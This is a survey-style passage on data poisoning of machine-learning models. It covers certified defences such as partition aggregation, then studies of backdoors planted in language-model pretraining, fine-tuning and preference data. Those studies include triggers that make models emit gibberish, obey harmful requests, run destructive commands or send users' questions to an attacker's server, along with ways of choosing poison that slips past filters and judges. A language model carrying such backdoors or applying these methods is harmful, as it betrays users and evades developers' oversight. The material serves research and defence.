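Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certify individual predictions without assuming anything about the data or the loss. Their method, DPA, has three steps:

1. Assign each example to a shard by a fixed rule that depends only on that example. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by the number of shards.
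2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Give each new input to all the models and return the class with the most votes.

If the rule assigned examples to shards by their position in the dataset instead, inserting one example could move every later one into a different shard. Training also has to be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort each shard and fix the random seeds.

An insertion or deletion affects one shard, and therefore at most one vote. The attacker does best by taking a vote from the winning class, which has $V_1$ votes, and giving it to the runner-up, which has $V_2$. After $k$ changes, the counts are at worst $V_1 - k$ and $V_2 + k$. The winner is still ahead if $V_1 - k > V_2 + k$, which for whole numbers means

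$$V_1 - V_2 \;\ge\; 2k + 1.$$

Suppose that 50 shards cast 30, 12 and 8 votes for three classes. The gap is 18, so the condition holds up to $k = 8$, when the worst possible result is 22 to 20. A ninth change could produce a tie. DPA breaks ties by a fixed order of the classes, so the certificate covers nine changes if the winner comes first in that order. The third class starts further behind and needs no separate check. Altering an image counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different shard, so a certificate for eight changes covers only four altered images.

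The argument holds whatever the poisoned examples look like, so it covers clean-label attacks and attacks designed against DPA. It also covers backdoors, because it applies to an input with a trigger as it does to any other input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not already fool models trained on clean data.

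The table shows results on clean test images. The last column gives the largest number of changes for which certified accuracy is still 50%.

| Dataset | Shards | Images per shard | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
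| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

A certificate cannot exceed half the number of shards, so adding shards raises the maximum possible certificate. But it also leaves each model with less data, so the models agree less often. A model can learn something useful about handwritten digits from twenty images, but it needs many more to learn about photographs.

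The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn features from all the images, without their labels, and only the labels need splitting into shards. With 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, this version was 89.0% accurate and guaranteed its predictions on half the test images against up to 392 label flips.

### Improving the vote

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, let the shards overlap. In one of their set-ups, they cut the data into 1,600 parts instead of 50 and trained 1,600 models on 32 parts each, so each model still used one fiftieth of the data. A poisoned example affects 32 of the 1,600 models, the same share as one in 50. But some of those 32 may already vote for the runner-up, so the attacker gains nothing from them, and changing the vote of a model that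 chose a third class reduces the winner's lead over the runner-up by only one vote instead of two. The developer can calculate the worst case from how each group of 32 voted, whereas with separate shards the attacker can pick ones whose models vote for the winner.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the votes for losing classes. The two leading classes go into a second round, in which every model votes for whichever of the two it scored higher. In the example with 30, 12 and 8 votes, suppose six of the eight models that chose the third class prefer the winner to the runner-up. The second round is then 36 to 14, and the attacker needs to change more than ten votes to reverse it. The attacker might instead try to get the third class into the run-off, which takes only two or three changes here. The certificate therefore also has to check how the winner would do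 against that class and whether the winner could miss the second round.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 shards, or with overlapping subsets of the same size. In the last row, 32 models with different random seeds are trained on each shard, and their averaged scores decide the shard's vote.

| Method | Models | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
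| DPA | 50 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
| Finite aggregation | 1,600 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Finite aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |
| Averaged models with run-off | 1,600 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 47.6% |

Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the averaging. Adding a run-off to averaged models raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 3.7 points, but a run-off needs no extra training. With 250 shards, training the models for DPA with a run-off took about 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 47.3 hours for a version of finite aggregation with 16 times as many models.

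These figures are calculated as if the attacker could use the whole budget separately against each test image, so they overstate the danger from an availability attack. When Wang and colleagues allowed a single change to the training data of a 50-shard DPA model, 67.9% of test images were classified correctly and individually certified, but accuracy over the whole test set could not fall below 68.8%. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates this kind of collective guarantee by finding the largest number of predictions that one attack can change at once.

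### Guarantees from randomness

Rosenfeld and colleagues protect against label flips by adding random ones. Imagine flipping each training label with probability $q$, training a model, recording its prediction for $x$, and repeating this many times. The final answer is the majority prediction, which occurs with probability $p$. If an attacker changes $r$ labels beforehand, the noisy datasets look much the same as before, because the random flips already produce many of the same combinations. With two classes, the majority stays the same as long as

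$$r \;\le\; \frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

If $p$ is 0.99, this covers 19 flips at $q = 0.4$ and none at $q = 0.1$. More noise gives a larger certificate for the same $p$, but also makes a large majority harder to get. Unlike the proofs for noise-tolerant losses, the guarantee holds even if the attacker picks each label individually.

Training thousands of models would take a lot of compute, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use least squares on fixed features. The prediction is then a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can bound $p$ without sampling. On 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, 23 label flips were enough to change an undefended model's prediction for more than 99% of the test images. The smoothed model's certified accuracy against 23 flips was 81.3%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was still 50% at 175 flips, less than half the number that Levine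 and Feizi's label-only method covered.

Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data and takes a majority vote. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, report 91.1% certified accuracy on MNIST against 100 changes. DPA with 1,200 shards reaches 92.1% against 100 insertions or deletions. But an altered image counts as one change under bagging and two under DPA, so DPA's certified accuracy against 100 altered images is 86.5%. On CIFAR-10, DPA has the higher certified accuracy at 10 and 20 changes. Bagging also has a small chance of issuing a false certificate, because it estimates the vote from a limited number of random samples.

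Differential privacy started as a way of protecting the people whose data a model learns from. It requires that one person's data make little difference to the trained model, which also limits what one poisoned example can do. Formally, take a randomised training algorithm $M$, any two datasets $A$ and $B$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible models. The algorithm is private with parameters $a$ (usually written $\epsilon$) and $\delta$ if

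$$\Pr[M(A)\in S] \;\le\; e^{a}\,\Pr[M(B)\in S] + \delta.$$

Developers usually achieve this by clipping each example's gradient and adding noise. Here, $S$ could be all the models that misclassify a certain photograph. If an attacker replaces $k$ examples, applying the inequality to one replacement after another gives the group-privacy bound

$$\Pr[M(D')\in S] \;\le\; e^{ka}\,\Pr[M(D)\in S] + \delta\,\frac{e^{ka}-1}{e^{a}-1}.$$

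With $a = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, a failure that has a 1% chance on clean data has at most a 2.7% chance with 10 poisoned examples. With 50, the bound is 148%, which gives no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 100%. A stronger guarantee requires more noise, which lowers accuracy.

### Bounds carried through training

All the methods so far for certifying single predictions change how the developer trains. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) instead analyse an ordinary training run in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. They keep an interval for each parameter, wide enough to contain any value the attacker could produce. At each step they bound the gradient over all parameter values in the intervals and all allowed changes to the current batch, then widen the intervals to match. If every model within the final intervals gives the same answer for $x$,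 the prediction is certified. The developer deploys only one model, and the calculation typically takes less than twice as long as normal training.

If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the developer also has to clip the gradients, because otherwise a single example could move the parameters any distance. Even with clipping, the intervals grow quickly. Suppose each batch has 1,000 examples, ten of them poisoned, and gradients are clipped to between $-1$ and $1$. Each poisoned example can move the average gradient by up to 0.002, so ten can move it by up to 0.02. With a step size of 0.1, each parameter can then move by up to an extra 0.002 in either direction at every step. After 1,000 steps that adds up to 2, which is larger than most weights in a typical network. Wider intervals also make the next gradient less certain, which speeds up the growth.

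The method is pessimistic because it assumes the attacker can choose the worst examples separately for each parameter, whereas a real attacker must use the same examples for all of them. The bounds also tend to loosen exponentially with the network's depth. Useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches and fewer passes over the data than usual. In a comparison on MNIST with label flips, the method was never better than DPA. It did better when the researchers retrained only the last layer of a small network to separate normal from abnormal retinal scans. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before retraining until about 600 labels in each batch of 6,000 were wrong.

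Researchers have since tried to tighten the bounds. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) express the whole training run as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a framework that is also complete, meaning it certifies every prediction that is safe. Exact answers take a lot of computation, since solving mixed-integer programs is NP-hard in general. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that finding the exact number of changes a prediction can withstand is NP-complete even for linear classifiers.

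### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand. Suppose that even the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify an input $x$ reliably. They conjecture that with a training set of $N$ examples, no defence can withstand more than about $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Beyond that, some attack could make the learner do no better on $x$ than random guessing.

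The intuition is that if one example in $n$ is poisoned, a random sample of $n$ examples will contain one poisoned example on average. The researchers proved the conjecture in several simple cases. One has $m$ equally common inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner can only memorise. It needs about $m$ examples before it is likely to have seen $x$. A dataset of $N$ examples contains about $N/m$ copies of $x$, and an attacker can make the learner get $x$ wrong by mislabelling enough of them, as in Kearns and Li's argument about rare inputs.

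If the conjecture is true, DPA is already optimal up to a constant factor. DPA splits $N$ training examples into $N/n$ shards of $n$ examples and trains one model on each. If 60% of the models choose the right class and 40% the runner-up, the gap is $0.2N/n$ votes, and the certificate covers about $0.1N/n$ changes. For a fixed $n$, a larger dataset therefore raises the number of poisoned examples that the developer can tolerate, but not their share of the dataset.

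Learning from fewer examples would then give stronger certificates. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving DPA's models better data augmentation (randomly transformed copies of the training images). At similar certified accuracy, this roughly doubled the number of changes the certificates covered on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on a traffic-sign dataset. The label-only version of DPA fits this pattern, because models that start with good features need few labels.

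A constant factor can still matter a lot in practice, as the gains from averaging models show. The conjecture also concerns one test input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it overestimates the damage from availability attacks, because poison that works against one test input may not work against others.

### Accuracy, computation and budgets

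DPA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 70% with 50 shards, while a ResNet-18 trained on the whole dataset reaches about 95%. Some of that gap comes from the different network designs, but the drop from 70% to 45% as the number of shards rises to 1,000 comes from splitting the data. Training is fairly quick, since each of the 50 models took about a minute and a half. Using the ensemble takes more computation, because every prediction requires running all 50 models, or 3,000 in the largest MNIST experiment.

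Many attacks also use far more poison than these certificates cover. In the 2021 benchmark, the attacker could alter 500 CIFAR-10 images, which DPA counts as 1,000 changes. With 50 shards, DPA can certify against at most 25 changes. The backdoor that needed 75 mislabelled images also exceeds that limit, and someone who buys lapsed domains can replace tens of thousands of images. Certificates this small are useful mainly against attacks that rely on a few examples, such as the single altered dog photograph in the feature-collision experiments.

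An attack that uses more poisoned images than the certificate covers may still fail. If 500 poisoned images are spread evenly over 50 shards, each model trains on 1,000 images, ten of them poisoned, and the attacker has to mislead enough models to change the vote. The poisoning rate in each shard is the same as in the full dataset, but the count is fifty times smaller. This should weaken attacks whose success depends on the count, though only experiments can show by how much.

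## Poisoning language models in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge corpus, mostly text from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers (called instruction tuning when the prompts are instructions). Training on human preferences usually follows, and often further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Anyone can put text on the web, whereas developers can control fine-tuning data more easily. But poison in the pretraining corpus is mixed with far more clean text, and its effect has to last through all the later stages.

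How hard it is to poison a model's pretraining data depends on whether the attacker needs a certain share of the corpus or a fixed number of texts. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which is 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. If an attack needs 0.1% of the corpus, the attacker has to place 260 million tokens, and ten times as many for a model ten times larger. If it needs a fixed number of texts, larger models are no harder to poison, and their larger corpora offer more places to hide the texts.

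### A hundred poisoned instructions

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5 language models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples from ten sentiment and toxicity datasets. The attack was meant to make the model judge any text containing a chosen phrase as positive. With 100 mislabelled examples, a 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of the negative texts containing the phrase, averaged over thirteen tasks it had not trained on. Its accuracy on other texts did not fall. A clean-label version of the attack, in which the poisoned examples were correctly labelled, reached 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400.

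In a more ambitious attack, Wan and colleagues tried to make the phrase ruin the model's output on any task. The attack was much more effective when the poisoned examples were spread over many training tasks. With 756 poisoned examples in only two tasks, the phrase lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. When the same number of examples was spread over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points.

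Larger models were more vulnerable to the sentiment attack but less vulnerable to the general one.

### From pretraining to a finished chatbot

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison from pretraining survives into a finished chatbot. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. Then they applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the attacks used a trigger and were meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or obey harmful requests. A fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over another, or a false fact over a true one.

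All but one of the attacks still had a measurable effect at the end of training. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts. The attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests failed. The poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

Zhang and colleagues then lowered the poisoning rate for the gibberish attack and found that it clearly worked at rates of 0.001% and above. They estimate that someone who times Wikipedia edits to coincide with its snapshots could control up to 0.27% of the corpus they sampled from. They trained every model on the same number of tokens, 100 billion, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the poison's share of the data from the effect of its absolute amount.

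### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data by adding clean data while keeping the poison fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

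The backdoor again produced gibberish when the trigger appeared. To measure this, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of $T$ tokens, to which a language model gives the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big).$$

Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. An output has a perplexity of 100 if every token in it has a probability of 1%.

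With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model on its usual amount of data. The same number of documents therefore sufficed for the largest model at a share about 20 times smaller. The earlier results are consistent with this. The threshold here lies between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens, and the 2024 attack began to work clearly somewhere between 100,000 and a million.

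This is roughly what one would expect if clean text does little to weaken a backdoor. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset any weakening from the extra clean data.

The researchers also tried a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway checkpoint, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. More were needed when many fell into the same batch, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

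The pattern also held in supervised fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. For $k$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, they fitted the formula

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{k}}.$$

According to this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only three or four. The formula's exact form is uncertain because others would fit the data about as well. In experiments that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at every dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000.

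The number of poisoned examples needed depends on training conditions, however. Cutting GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number from 20 to 90. Data order also matters, since a long run of clean data reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero when all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning.

### More complex behaviour

Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. Experiments with command-line agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), suggest that it does. In that study, at least one of 32 attempts contained the attacker's command for about 92% of prompts, so the chance on a single attempt is lower. That rate was for a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's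 request, and it was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string.

Those results took roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. With the rare trigger and 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish, the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. The comparison is rough, because the agents had been through several further stages of training and the low-rate result comes from a single run. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor.

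### Choosing the poisoned examples

On the other hand, fewer than 250 documents might be enough even for gibberish, because the researchers did not look for the most effective ones. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of examples can matter. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to do one of three things when a trigger appeared: refuse an ordinary request, answer with a destructive command, or agree to a harmful request. With the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they poisoned.

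Because testing every possible set would take too many training runs, the researchers ran a few hundred or more small trials and trained a separate model to predict from a set's text how well it would work. They ranked many sets by its predictions and tested only the most promising. In full-scale fine-tuning, with five or nine poisoned examples and about a thousand clean ones, the chosen sets succeeded 80%, 69% and 58% of the time on the three behaviours, compared with averages of 20%, 29% and 34% for random sets.

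Scoring each example separately works less well, because the examples interact. In one small-scale test, a carefully built set of two examples had no effect, while sets of three and four had success rates of 33% and 76%. Four copies of the best single example had no effect.

An attacker needs many trial runs to do this, and the benefit transfers only partly to other models. Sets chosen on Llama beat random ones on six of nine other models for two of the behaviours and on four of nine for the destructive command. Even so, a developer who tests a model with randomly chosen poison may badly underestimate the worst case. Muhamed and colleagues backdoored Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, with access only to a fine-tuning service, using two poisoned examples and 200 clean ones. The success rate was 72%, against an average of 16% for random pairs.

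Near the minimum, the amount of clean data can matter. Doubling the clean data for Llama and training on the whole dataset at each step stopped the chosen sets from working. With ordinary training in small batches, some runs still reached 71%.

### When clean data strengthen the poison

Clean data can also make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tried to train Qwen3-8B to answer in German whenever a prompt contained a certain name. Fine-tuning on 5,000 poisoned examples alone had no effect. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind of task, without the name, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts with the name and to none without it. When the dataset was fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest with 30% of them poisoned and absent with all of them poisoned.

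The same thing happened with a small image classifier. Mislabelled images with a patch in the corner had little effect on new kinds of digits until the researchers added correctly labelled images without the patch. The share of patched test digits that the classifier mislabelled as intended then rose from 9.8% to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In a simple version, the model can attribute the unwanted behaviour to the kind of task, with weight $a$, or to the trigger, with weight $b$. Each of $P$ poisoned examples contains both and shows the behaviour, while each of $C$ clean examples contains only the task and does not. Training minimises

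$$P(1-a-b)^2 + C a^2 + \lambda_a a^2 + \lambda_b b^2,$$

where the last two terms penalise large weights. If $P$ is large, $a+b$ is close to 1, and

$$b \approx \frac{C+\lambda_a}{C+\lambda_a+\lambda_b}.$$

Suppose the model learns to associate the behaviour with the task more easily than with the trigger, so that $\lambda_a = 1$ and $\lambda_b = 9$. Without clean examples, $b$ is only 0.1, and the trigger has little effect in conversations unrelated to the task. With 90 clean examples, $b$ rises to 0.91.

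The clean data have to resemble the poisoned data for this to work. Unrelated instructions alone did not produce the effect, which also still required enough poisoned examples. This may be relevant to the fine-tuning experiments on Llama, because each of those datasets contained equal numbers of poisoned examples with the trigger and refusals of harmful requests without it. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

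### What later training does to a backdoor

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, use the term persistence for how well an attack keeps working after further training or under other new conditions. The evidence on persistence is mixed. Hu and colleagues cite the 250-document study as showing that backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but that study did not test either on its gibberish models. In its tests of the language-switching backdoor, further training on about 100 German questions with English answers reduced the success rate to below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero on Pythia.

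Those examples trained the model directly against the unwanted behaviour, as safety training did with the harmful-request backdoor in the 2024 experiments. The backdoored command-line agents received no such training. Their success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Later training probably removes a backdoor when it covers the same behaviour and otherwise leaves it mostly intact. Even when it does cover the behaviour, safety training can fail. Evan Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors they had planted by fine-tuning could survive it, particularly in larger models.

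Reinforcement learning can make a backdoor stronger if the backdoor helps the model earn rewards. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 so that the models would occasionally send a user's question to an attacker's server, which returned good answers. Before reinforcement learning, the models contacted the server in at most 0.2% of cases. Afterwards, they did so in 40% to 98% of cases on the kinds of tasks they had trained on and 13% to 30% on others. The data and rewards used for reinforcement learning were clean.

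Suppose that a share $p$ of the model's answers use the server, and that doing so raises the expected reward by $\Delta$. If the model adjusts the log-odds $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ to increase its average reward $R$, then

$$\frac{dR}{ds} = p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

At $p = 0.001$ the push towards using the server is only about $0.001\,\Delta$, but at $p = 0.5$ it is 250 times stronger. This fits the behaviour of Qwen3-8B, which did not contact the server in the first 144 steps and did so almost every time by step 300. It also suggests why reinforcement learning may never amplify a weak backdoor. With a lower poisoning rate of 2%, the same 600 steps did not amplify it.

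The attack has demanding requirements. The training environment must allow internet connections, the attacker must keep the server running, and $\Delta$ must be positive. Reinforcement learning left the backdoor in Syros and colleagues' coding agents about as strong as before, and those agents would have earned no reward for running a harmful command.

### False medical text

Poison can also do harm without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a public training corpus, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely than clean models to repeat medical errors but scored as well on the usual medical benchmarks. According to the paper's figures for vaccines, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with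 2,000 false articles, which cost \$5 to generate, increased harmful content by 4.8%.

This effect is much smaller than that of a successful backdoor, which is unsurprising because the corpus also contains accurate text about vaccines that counteracts the false text. For misinformation, the share of false text on the topic therefore probably matters more than the number of false articles. Such misinformation is dangerous because it can affect any patient who asks about the topic. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a clinical review, describes poisoning as a real concern but describes malicious instructions in web pages or clinical notes as often more pressing for tools already in use.

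### Filtering text

If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, a filter has to leave fewer than that number in the corpus. The gibberish attack failed with 100 documents, so if the attacker plants 250, a filter that removes just over 60% of them is enough. If the attacker plants 2,500, the filter has to remove more than 96%. False alarms also matter at this scale, because a filter that wrongly rejects 1% of a corpus of 260 million documents discards 2.6 million clean ones.

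Deduplication removes nearly identical documents, so it stops an attacker who posts the same text many times. It does little against an attacker who varies the wording, and a few thousand different articles are easy to generate.

A perplexity filter removes text to which a language model assigns very low probability. It could catch documents full of gibberish, but it would also reject some unusual genuine text. Zhang and colleagues expect their poison for product preferences and for leaking instructions to pass most filters because it is written in ordinary English. The most effective poison for the command-line agents was also ordinary prose.

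For fine-tuning data, a developer can remove the examples with the highest loss. In experiments on T5, Wan and colleagues removed half the poison by discarding the 6.3% of the training set with the highest loss. After retraining, the misclassification rate fell from 92.8% to 35.2%, and accuracy fell by 3%. This worked only with a model that had trained for two epochs (passes over the data). After six, the model had learned the poisoned examples, and removing half of them would have required discarding 53.2% of the data. Stopping training after two epochs, without removing any data, lowered the misclassification rate to 21.4% and accuracy by 4.5%.

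A developer can also ask another language model to judge each text or paraphrase it. Judges can recognise openly harmful content, and paraphrasing can destroy a trigger that depends on exact wording. Neither helps much if the harm lies in a plausible claim that keeps its meaning when reworded. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that survived all eleven data-level defences tested, including judges and paraphrasing. The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned data, not the number of examples. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) also found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

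Judges also have trouble spotting a model's suspicious behaviour during training. Lai and colleagues asked a language model to look for such behaviour in a sample of transcripts from reinforcement learning. With the best of several prompts, the judge flagged 22 transcripts, only one of which was a true case of the backdoor. Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably have noticed the calls to the server.

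A developer can check a model's outputs as well as scan the model for backdoors. Alber and colleagues compared medical answers with a database of known relationships between medical concepts and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Their F1 score of 85.7%, which combines that figure with the share of flags that were correct, implies that about one flag in five was a false alarm. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what agents can do and requiring confirmation before risky commands. Neither defence requires knowing the trigger, but both would be much less useful against a coding assistant that adds a subtle security flaw to an otherwise ordinary program.

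## How a poisoned comparison changes a preference-trained model

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train a chatbot on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which an annotator has marked as better. A dishonest annotator can poison a pair by marking the worse response instead. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the developer uses the pairs to train a reward model that scores responses, then trains the chatbot to score well. In DPO (direct preference optimization), the developer trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves. A flipped label therefore affects the chatbot through the reward model in RLHF and directly in DPO.

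### From comparisons to rewards

Both methods usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\Pr[y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x] = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

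If the rewards are equal, the annotator picks each response half the time. The annotator picks the response with the higher reward 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and 88% of the time when it is 2.

A reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, is typically a language model whose last layer outputs a single number. Let $y_w$ be the response marked as better in a pair and $y_l$ the other one. Training on $N$ pairs minimises

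$$L(\phi) = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B to one prompt, and 80 prefer A. For that prompt alone, the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by $\ln(80/20) \approx 1.39$. If an attacker flips 40 of the votes for A, the loss is lowest when the difference is $\ln(40/60) \approx -0.41$, so the reward model ranks B higher.

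The developer then trains the chatbot's policy $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model as it was before preference training. The second term, averaged over the model's own responses, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the model moves away from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this change. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of responses for which the reward model is accurate.

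For a given reward $r$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If A and B were equally likely at the start and $\beta = 0.5$, honest votes lead to a policy that gives A 16 times as often as B. After the 40 flips, it gives A 0.44 times as often. A smaller $\beta$ magnifies both the honest preference and the poisoned one.

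Rafailov and colleagues obtained DPO by solving that equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \log\sigma(z_i), \qquad z_i = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}.$$

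The quantity $z$ replaces the reward gap, and the developer no longer needs a separate reward model. In the ideal case, RLHF and DPO have the same best policy, so the 40 flips would do the same harm in both. In practice, the harm differs because the two methods train towards that policy in different ways.

### A flipped pair in RLHF and in DPO

In RLHF, a flipped pair is used only to train the reward model. It lowers the score of the better response and raises that of the worse one. It also changes the scores of similar responses to other prompts, because the reward model uses the same parameters for all of them. The chatbot learns from the scores of responses it generates itself, so a false score affects it only if it generates responses that receive that score.

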